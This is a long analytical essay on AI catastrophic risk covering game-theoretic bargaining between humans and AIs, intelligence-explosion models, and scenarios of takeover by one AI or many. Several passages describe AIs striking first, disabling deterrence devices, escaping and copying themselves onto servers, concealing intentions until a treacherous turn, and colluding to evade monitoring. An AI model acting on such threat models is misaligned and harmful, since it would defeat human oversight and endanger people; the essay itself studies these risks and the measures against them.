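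Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. Promising not to delete them helps only under some conditions. Suppose humans still exploit AIs but treat them well enough that obedient AIs get a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, which would bring them 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone. But if the payoff for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement is possible, because humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep AIs obedient and would end up with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving AIs alone. AIs would also doubt the promise, because keeping it would lower humans' payoff.

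A treaty in which both sides agree not to attack fails because no court would be left to hear the case if one side broke it and won.

Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for some computing time to use as it likes. Without enforcement, this is a small prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both perform, but if only one performs, it gets 0 and the one that cheats gets 5. With enforcement, the side that cheats has to pay damages that leave both with 2, so it does better by performing and getting 3. The AI must be able to own what it earns, or its owner could confiscate the proceeds. It must also be able to sue over deliberate harm, or people could force it into agreements by threatening to destroy it.

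A single trade worth 3 can't compete with a prize of 5,000, but trade can continue and a successful attack ends it. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AIs trade | 0; 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

If each side expects the other to trade, trading is now the best choice for both. The proposal also gives AIs a reason to want the courts to survive, since the courts protect the AIs' earnings as well as Rosa's land.

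### How much work repetition has to do

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting in their main model and say it would generally just increase the number of trades required. That holds only if the discounting is very light. If each round of trade has a probability c of leading to another, the expected value of all future trade is 3/(1 − c). This exceeds 5,000 only if the chance of trade ending is below 0.06% per round. With a 0.1% chance, trade is worth at most 3,000, and no number of rounds makes it worth as much as an attack. The parties must therefore expect peace to last much longer than a single trade takes.

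In the model, 5,000 is also an attacker's total, as if the attacker lost everything it had earned from trade. Salib and Goldstein's appendix uses smaller numbers, with a gain of 4 for each round of cooperation and a total of 10 for a one-sided attack. Cooperating for three rounds earns 12, more than the attack. But if an attacker could keep its earlier earnings, it could cooperate twice and attack in the third round, for a total of 18. The prospect of future trade restrains such an attacker, so it matters a great deal that nobody knows when trade will end. Salib and Goldstein do say that cooperation in the main model requires a game with no set last round.

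Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack does better to attack first. Both peace and war are then stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. If trade is worth 5,100 in total, a side should attack when it sees more than about a 9% chance of being attacked. If trade is worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 trades, the threshold rises to 50%. Salib and Goldstein think AI rights would help by showing that humans intend to cooperate. They recommend granting these rights before AIs are dangerous, because doing so would then be a sacrifice for humans and more convincing to AIs.

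They support this general idea with evidence from human conflicts. In one experiment, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. The evidence on trade between countries is more mixed, though a review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. All of this evidence concerns groups of people, none of which could replace the others' labor and run their economy without them.

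Trade with AIs also has to remain worthwhile, which Salib and Goldstein say depends on what the AI is short of. Their example is an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at every task. If it is short of chips, it may still hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't run on chips and their work frees the AI's chips for finding primes. If it is short of energy, the arrangement fails, because people need energy too and use it less efficiently. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the AI would then want to seize the world's power supply and let people starve, but they suggest that a very capable AI might remove the shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors.

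That reply has the same weakness as the appeal to the size of the solar system. An AI with more energy may still want the energy that people use. That depends on whether it can put an additional unit of energy to good use, however large the total.

### Will a growing power keep its bargain?

An AI that trades profitably may grow stronger. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the puzzle with a simple case. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 40% of the original resources to each. Any division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

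One of Fearon's answers is that a bargain may require a promise that one side will later have no reason to keep. For example, humans and AIs might divide 100 units of resources now and another 100 later. A war now would destroy a fifth of the resources in each period, and the winner would keep the rest. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance of winning one later.

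- If humans fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 units in each period, or 128 in total.
- If they wait, fighting later would be worth only 0.2 × 80 = 16 to them, so the AIs can offer them little more than that.
- Even if the AIs gave up all 100 units today, humans would end up with about 116.

Humans therefore attack, although both sides would do better with a permanent split of 65 to 35. That split would give humans 130 in total and the AIs 70, compared with the 32 the AIs would get from a war today. But the AIs can't bind their future selves, even if they are sincere today. They could get 64 in the second period by fighting, so nobody can expect them to settle for 35.

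Salib and Goldstein call this danger the "Thucydides Trap" and argue that rights to trade avoid it because trade creates new value. Suppose peaceful trade adds 40 units in the second period of the example. If humans could count on half of that, waiting would be worth up to 136 and they wouldn't attack. But if the AIs can make a final offer once they are stronger, they can keep the whole gain and still leave humans with 16. Trade prevents the war only if humans can expect a share of its benefits after they have lost most of their power.

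Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the standard models predict a rising power won't start a war, because it gains by waiting. On this reasoning, an AI would keep its bargain with humans while it was growing, and its good behavior during that time would reveal little about what it would do later. The immediate danger would come from humans who feared the future. Monteiro and Debs also note that weak but rising states have gone to war, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War, so the prediction isn't entirely reliable.

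Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism underlies three kinds of conflict: preventive wars, wars that start because striking first is an advantage, and conflicts over concessions that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich Crisis. Relations with AIs could involve all three, because AI systems may improve quickly, attacking first is an advantage under Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, and granting AIs property is a concession that could make them stronger.

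Fearon's other main explanation for war is that each side has private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe what it said about its own forces. An AI that concealed its abilities, or could not prove its limits, would create a similar problem. Salib and Goldstein therefore oppose giving AIs broad rights to privacy. They also oppose giving AIs the right to improve or copy themselves freely, which could shift the balance of power quickly.

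They accept that property could turn a moderately powerful AI into one that no longer needs people and has no reason to fear them. To prevent this, they suggest forbidding AIs to improve their own capabilities without oversight or to buy weapons and political influence. Humans could punish AIs by taking away their property and access to markets. They could also deter conflict, for instance with a shutdown system that works only some of the time or a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. These measures could slow a shift in power, but they too depend on enforcement, and an AI that relied on those chips would have a reason to disable the device before attacking.

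Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain if it has no rights, so even delaying the conflict is a gain. That follows from their prisoner's dilemma, but they acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. If humans and AIs could coexist without these rights, for example because developers kept reliable control, the comparison would favor rights less, and enriching a misaligned AI could make a later conflict harder to win. They think rights make no difference for an AI that is powerful enough to win with few losses and has nothing to gain from trade.

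The model also represents all AIs as one player. Several AIs might want to preserve the courts that enforce their contracts with one another, unless they could coordinate to leave humans out. Even without an attack, humans could gradually lose influence over those courts.

Relaxing the assumption of fixed rules therefore weakens the conclusion that an indifferent superintelligence would use up what people need. An AI that benefits from trade and could lose a conflict has good reason to pay for what it uses. Once it could win with little loss, it would keep paying only if the institutions that protect human property no longer depended on human strength. Neither contracts nor the gains from trade can guarantee that.

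## The intelligence explosion and fixed computing power

The faster AI improves, the less time people would have before an AI could win a conflict while losing little. If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, each generation might arrive sooner than the last. The possibility of such an intelligence explosion is one reason to think that a single project could turn its lead into control of the world, and that developers will feel pressure to go fast.

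The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

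Good's argument shows that the machine could build a better successor, but not that each successor would come sooner than the one before. The next design may be much harder to find, and finding it may require things besides intelligence, such as chips for testing ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's conclusion may fail for either reason. To find out whether it does, we need a model of how fast research gets harder.

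### When each doubling comes sooner

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine that AI systems have just become able to do all AI research and that nobody adds hardware. Further progress then has to come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data.

In their toy model, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish them in a month and a half. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes three quarters as long, and infinitely many doublings happen within eight months in the model. But if every doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress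 slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of AIs.

The general version uses a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research anyone has ever done in the field. One doubling of efficiency then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Twice as many AIs are doing that research, which gives

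time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling

At r = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before and takes 0.71 times as long. At r = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before and takes twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Each doubling takes | First four doublings, in days | Improvement in software |
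|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long as the last | 30, 60, 120, 240 | 13-fold after a year |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 30, 40, 54, 73 | 47-fold after a year |
| 1 | the same time | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 4,600-fold after a year |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 30, 21, 15, 11 | unlimited after 102 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 30, 19, 12, 8 | unlimited after 81 days |

Unlimited improvement is impossible, so r must eventually fall as software approaches the physical limits of its hardware. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think these limits lie just above the first AI that can replace human researchers. They also point out that progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. At r = 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months, which they consider roughly comparable to a year of progress in leading AI systems when they wrote, including gains from hardware growth.

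### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past data by comparing how fast software efficiency grew with how fast research effort grew. Ege Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, did this for image recognition, measuring research effort by the number of researchers who published on both computer vision and deep learning. Their median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

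Eth and Davidson think these figures leave out some of the progress. Developers also improve models after the main training run, and new models can do things that old ones couldn't do at all. Either could raise r by up to a factor of two, so they estimate r at about 1 to 4. They then lower the estimate to about 0.5 to 2, because all the measurements come from a time when hardware was growing, and that growth may have caused some of the progress.

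Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms made the initial training of language models 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale. This is some evidence that software progress would slow if computing power stopped growing, because new algorithms may help mainly on bigger computers.

The final range runs from clear deceleration to clear acceleration. The adjustments behind it are judgments, and a factor-of-two error in any of them could change the answer. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Epoch AI researchers Ho and Whitfill (2025) found that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1. They consider an explosion hard to rule out but warn that the available measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect.

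### Letting hardware grow

Eth and Davidson explicitly assume that hardware stays fixed, though they say it probably wouldn't. They chose this assumption to answer skeptics who think slow chip production would prevent an intelligence explosion. It makes their argument conservative, because more hardware can run more AI researchers.

The effect can be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If the capacity for running AI researchers grows at this rate and research needs nothing else, progress no longer fizzles out when r is below 1. Software eventually doubles every 7 × (1 − r)/r months, which is every seven months at r = 0.5 and every three months at r = 0.7.

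Better AI can also speed up hardware growth, because it earns money that developers spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues assign each feedback loop a strength and show that progress accelerates by itself when the strengths add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would fizzle out on its own, but progress would accelerate if the loops that run through money added another 0.5.

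Those loops are slower than software research, and they can stall for lack of electricity or capital. Local opposition can also stall them, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Still, an explosion is more likely if hardware can grow than if it is fixed.

### Research that needs experiments

The toy model also makes the argument bolder by assuming that an AI can write a paper just by thinking. Real AI researchers have to try out their ideas, which takes a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments. Some models of the intelligence explosion still leave out the computing power needed for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence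 Explosion* (2026) explicitly excludes the question of whether a shortage of it could prevent an explosion.

How well extra thought can make up for a lack of experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At one extreme, the elasticity is infinite and the inputs are perfect substitutes, so enough extra thought can make up for any lack of experiments. At the other, it is zero and the inputs are perfect complements, like drivers and trucks. A firm with ten trucks delivers no more by hiring an eleventh driver.

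Economists often describe the cases in between with this formula, where L is the amount of thought, K is the amount of experimental computing, σ is the elasticity, and both inputs have equal weight:

research effort = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose K and L both start at 1, and the number of AI researchers then grows a millionfold while experimental computing stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Growth in research effort |
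|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.9 | 90-fold |
| 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 250,000-fold |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 500,000-fold |

If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that adding AI researchers cannot raise. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for an explosion when all hardware stays fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is the same as before, r greater than 1. If it is below 1, ideas must get easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

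However, their condition is about whether progress can accelerate forever, and a great deal could happen before the acceleration stops. With equal weights, research effort can reach at most twice its starting level at an elasticity of 0.5, but 512 times that level at 0.9. A few hundred times today's research effort could transform AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of four developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the firms bought much more computing per employee, as they would if computing and researchers were good substitutes. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold.

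But the models that these firms trained also grew enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because each one needed far more computing. This version gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of perfect complements.

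The same data thus support both an explosion and a hard bottleneck, depending on what counts as an experiment. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. If the true share was constant, getting it wrong would not affect the estimates, but if it changed, the assumption could distort both, especially the second. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

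### Can better thinking make up for scarce experiments?

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. Many careful AI researchers could also catch design errors in advance, stop unpromising runs early, and work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better prompts and tools.

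The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model is designed so that more efficient software doesn't relieve the computing bottleneck. Such software reduces the computing an experiment needs, but it also lets the firm train a more capable model with the same computing, and experiments then have to be scaled up to stay useful. Learning from experiments a thousand times smaller would multiply the number of useful experiments by a thousand, but only once. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

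Time can also be a constraint, since training a leading model can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the last, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each run is only a tenth shorter than the last, the limit is 20 months. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but acknowledge that shortening the runs might use up too much of the efficiency gains.

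### Evidence from 2026

The supply of AI research labor can be tracked by measuring how long a task AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November and added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's plot had shown horizons doubling every four months, and the update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The four-month doubling time is shorter than the long-run figure of around seven months that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for 2019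 to 2025.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Longer horizons are good evidence that AI can do more of the work in AI research. They provide little evidence about the bottleneck, because developers' computing power was growing throughout the period, and nobody knows how the trend would have looked without that growth. The steeper trend isn't clear evidence of a feedback loop either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* connects a speed-up in several measures to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering,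 and cautions that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's update also includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

Evidence from inside a developer would be more direct. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. But METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if the speed has doubled, an intelligence explosion would require it to keep rising.

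*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether thought can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI, the same in every test, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. A model has a multiplier of 2 if it needs 10 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved with 20.

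The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. At this small scale, better decisions make up for scarce computing, and AI is quickly getting better at making them.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran two further tests that bear on the bottleneck. First, they made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while it waited for its experiments. It used computing power 1.38 times as efficiently, but the confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. They also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible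 prediction, and if the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by around 2030.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to research at the largest scale, where experiments use far more than one chip and developers run many at once. The problems in TasteVal also come with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method for four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the sample was too small to be sure the drop was real.

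Moreover, the time models need to match the experts' results is falling much faster than the quality of their final solutions is rising. That quality has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but the human experts invented nothing either. Forty hours on one chip may therefore be too little to show whether AI can supply the new ideas an explosion would need or only refine existing ones.

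TasteVal is therefore evidence against perfect complements for small experiments. It can't show which version of Whitfill and Wu's model is right, because the versions differ on whether small experiments will remain informative as the largest models grow.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI research is to the threshold at which software progress sustains its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Under their best guesses for the other quantities, AI research reaches the threshold if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

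For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since the company launched its coding agent in early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, though the survey probably overstates the gain. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have required a more than ninefold gain. They conclude that the loop isn't currently self-sustaining but has been getting stronger.

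Cunningham and colleagues' calculation leaves out improvements in the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn add these and find that the loop of AI improving AI could sustain itself under most of the original assumptions if AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop could sustain itself only under the more favorable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

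### What forecasters expect

Eth and Davidson gave a 30% to 60% chance of a software explosion if AI took over AI research, hardware stayed fixed and people didn't intervene. Davidson and Houlden later estimated in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that software improvements alone had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

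Other forecasts concern different events, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. In a 2025 survey by METR, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system would show that AI can do the research, but each successor might still take longer to build than the last.

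The TasteVal results make the more aggressive forecasts look more plausible. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. The estimated chance that better research judgment alone would set off an intelligence explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The new estimates assume that the recent trend continues and that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast.

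Skeptics mostly point to inputs that thought can't replace. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ege Erdil, who led the estimates of r at Epoch AI, and others for the concern that AI could run short of high-quality data. If so, better algorithms would have too little to learn from, however many AI researchers there were. Others reply that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data, or that AI could help produce more of it.

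New chips can run both experiments and AI researchers, so hardware and experiments also have to be considered together. Suppose researchers and experiments are perfect complements and experiments are the scarce input. Research effort then grows only as fast as the number of experiments. If computing power for experiments doubles every seven months and r is 2, software doubles every three and a half months, which is fast but steady. If the computing power each useful experiment needs also grows as fast as the hardware, the number of experiments stays the same and software progress slows.

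Good's conclusion is therefore weaker if research needs more than thought. An explosion is a serious possibility, and growing hardware makes it more likely, but a machine that designs machines better than people do isn't enough to guarantee one. An explosion also requires that AI researchers keep learning more from each experiment, or that the supply of experiments grows faster and faster.

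## Takeover by one AI and a world with many

An intelligence explosion would be most dangerous if it left one AI so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Whether that happened would depend on how capable everyone else, including other AIs, had become by then.

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) distinguishes several forms of decisive strategic advantage. One AI may be able to disempower humanity alone, or several may be able to do so only by working together. AIs could also take power from people without coordinating. For example, one AI might escape from a company and copy itself onto servers in one country, and an unrelated AI might do the same elsewhere a few days or months later.

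| Who could disempower humanity | What a catastrophe requires | How people could avoid the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to any single AI |
| Several AIs together | They all try, and they coordinate | Depend less on AIs to restrain other AIs, or stop AIs from coordinating |
| Several AIs separately, within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | Very hard, because stopping coordination isn't enough |
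| Several AIs separately, over a long time | They all seek power at some point | Notice and correct each case before the next |

People often say that humanity has to get AI alignment right on the "first critical try", because nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone. For Carlsmith, this is the first time that AIs could take over if they tried, so that safety depends on what they choose to do. Having to succeed on the first try need not be alarming. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water couldn't learn from the mistake if the water contained deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. The moon landing worked the first time because engineers had learned enough from less risky projects. A critical try is frightening if failure is fairly likely and safer practice teaches too little, for instance because an AI behaves well only until it can take over.

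Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly avoid a first critical try with a single AI by keeping power spread out and continually improving defenses. Avoiding one with a group of AIs is harder. Suppose people can restrain one powerful AI only with the help of three others. The four together may then have an advantage over people that the first AI lacks, though they may be unable to use it if they have no unmonitored way to communicate. People could also rely on AI systems that don't pursue goals, on tools whose workings they can verify, or on technology that favors defenders. But Carlsmith expects that if AI development continues unabated, some group of AIs will eventually be able to take over.

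### From a fast lead to control of the world

The best-known account of takeover by a single AI is in Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*. Going by the summary that Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, wrote for a reading group, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One project is the first whose AI begins to improve very rapidly. In past technological races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead.
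2. Because the AI improves so fast, a short lead in time becomes a huge lead in capability.
3. The gap gives the project or its AI a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The AI uses this advantage to create a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

A misaligned AI that is still too weak may hide its intentions until nobody can resist it, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

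The third step assumes that rivals are absent or far behind. Bostrom states this assumption explicitly and discusses what could narrow the gap, including the spread of ideas and governments that regulate or seize the leading project. Others who repeat the argument tend to leave the assumption out. For example, what Carlsmith considers the standard version of the worry about critical tries starts only from the premise that someone will at some point build an AI that could take over.

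The size of the gap depends on the length of the lead, L, and the time it takes capability to double, D:

gap in capability = 2^(L/D)

A leader six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, 64 times if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times if it doubles every two weeks. Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A six-month lead would therefore be enough only if capability doubled about every two weeks throughout, or if growth accelerated sharply.

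How far a leader gets ahead depends heavily on r, the measure, estimated earlier, of how readily research improves software. Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days and a rival starts six months after the leader. At r = 2, the leader's explosion would be over before the rival began. At r = 0.7, the leader would be only about 14 times as capable as the rival when the rival started.

Christiano also doubts that a small group would keep its technology to itself. Wider deployment makes a technology more useful, so inventors usually sell or lease it, and in wartime they share it with allies. A small group that hoards its technology usually falls behind, because the rest of the world does more research. Katja Grace adds that AI could far surpass humanity in total capability without any one AI gaining a decisive advantage, because different people might control different copies and use them for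 different purposes.

An AI may not have to outproduce the world to take it over. One reader of Grace's post objects that it might be enough to overpower the world's armies, or to steal faster than the economy grows. Christiano replies that AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it plunder theirs. Another reader mentions Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered large empires with a few hundred men each. A third points out that they had many local allies, but an AI might have allies too. It could advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge, so it might take over despite strong rivals if it can set them against one another.

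A project might also gain a decisive lead if progress is slower. Kokotajlo (2019) argued for this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, against the view that trade, theft of technology and opposing coalitions would keep the leading project in check. Kokotajlo later wrote that the argument contained a big mistake, so the case for takeover by one AI still rests mostly on rapid progress.

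Rivals can also make an AI more dangerous. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) notes that an AI might turn on its creators early, without trying to take over the world, to defend itself against more powerful AIs. An AI with no competitors would have less reason to act before it was ready. An AI could do enormous harm without a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala calls the ability to cause a catastrophe for human society a "major strategic advantage", and gives the example of a premature plan that kills hundreds of millions of people.

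### People with tools and AIs that watch one another

A later essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), questions whether a somewhat superhuman AI could overpower humanity at all. People owe most of their power to society, which accumulates knowledge and lets them work together. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. An AI a little smarter than von Neumann shouldn't be able to do the whole project alone.

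The amount of AI labor therefore matters as much as how clever each system is. Grace thinks AIs with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, whereas AIs with the total ability of a million human civilizations probably could. If the amount grew gradually, people would get practice dealing with power-seeking AIs while those AIs were still weak.

People can also use AI themselves. An AI agent making pictures in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 with an AI image generator. If people always have tools about as capable as the most capable agents, agents may never gain an overwhelming lead. Grace acknowledges that agents would keep some advantages, especially when a situation changes quickly, as it might well in a struggle for control. The most capable systems might also be available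 only as agents. Since 2022, developers have built agents that complete long software tasks on their own. The more people rely on agents as their tools, the closer they come to Carlsmith's problem of needing B, C and D to restrain A.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that people could safely rely on such systems even if they couldn't trust any one of them. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) describes an arrangement similar to a human organization. Several AI systems compete to propose plans and criticize them, and people choose a plan with advice from other systems. Specialized agents then carry it out in small steps while separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

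The usual objection is that the AIs would collude. Drexler replies that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly, and can succeed even if some refuse to take part. Designers can change all of these conditions. They can use many different systems, restrict communication, withhold information about the wider situation, and give each system separate tasks with no memory of earlier ones. They can also arrange the work so that a single honest critic can expose a bad plan.

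Critics answer that systems much smarter than people would recognize a chance to gain by cooperating, even if their goals differed, and might find a way to do it that no designer foresaw. Suppose two AIs want control of the world for unrelated purposes, and each values having it at 1 and every other outcome at 0. Each can expect 0.5 if they overthrow humanity and toss a coin for the world, but gets 0 if they expose each other and people shut both down. The game is therefore not constant-sum, and both gain by plotting together.

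However, the plot may fail, and the loser of the coin toss may refuse to accept the result. If the plot has a 50% chance of success, it is worth only 0.25 to each AI, even if both would honor the toss. People could then prevent it by offering an AI that informs on the plot something worth more than 0.25, such as resources for its own purposes. The offer has to be credible, and it becomes less attractive as the plot becomes more likely to succeed.

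Drexler's argument shows at most that people could build systems that don't collude, not that an economy with many AIs will be free of collusion. Agents meet several of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion if they run on the same underlying model, remember past dealings and exchange messages freely.

### How much safety comes from numbers

Suppose ten AIs learn of a plot, and each would report it with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, the probability that none reports it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the chance of at least one report is 89%. If they are copies that act alike, the chance is only 20%, the same as for one AI. In general, with n independent AIs that each do something with probability p, the chance that at least one does it is

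1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same formula applies to misbehavior. In the table, each AI is assumed to have a 20% chance of reporting a plot and a 1% chance of attempting something dangerous.

| Number of AIs | At least one reports | At least one misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 10, independent | 89% | 10% |
| 100, independent | almost 100% | 63% |
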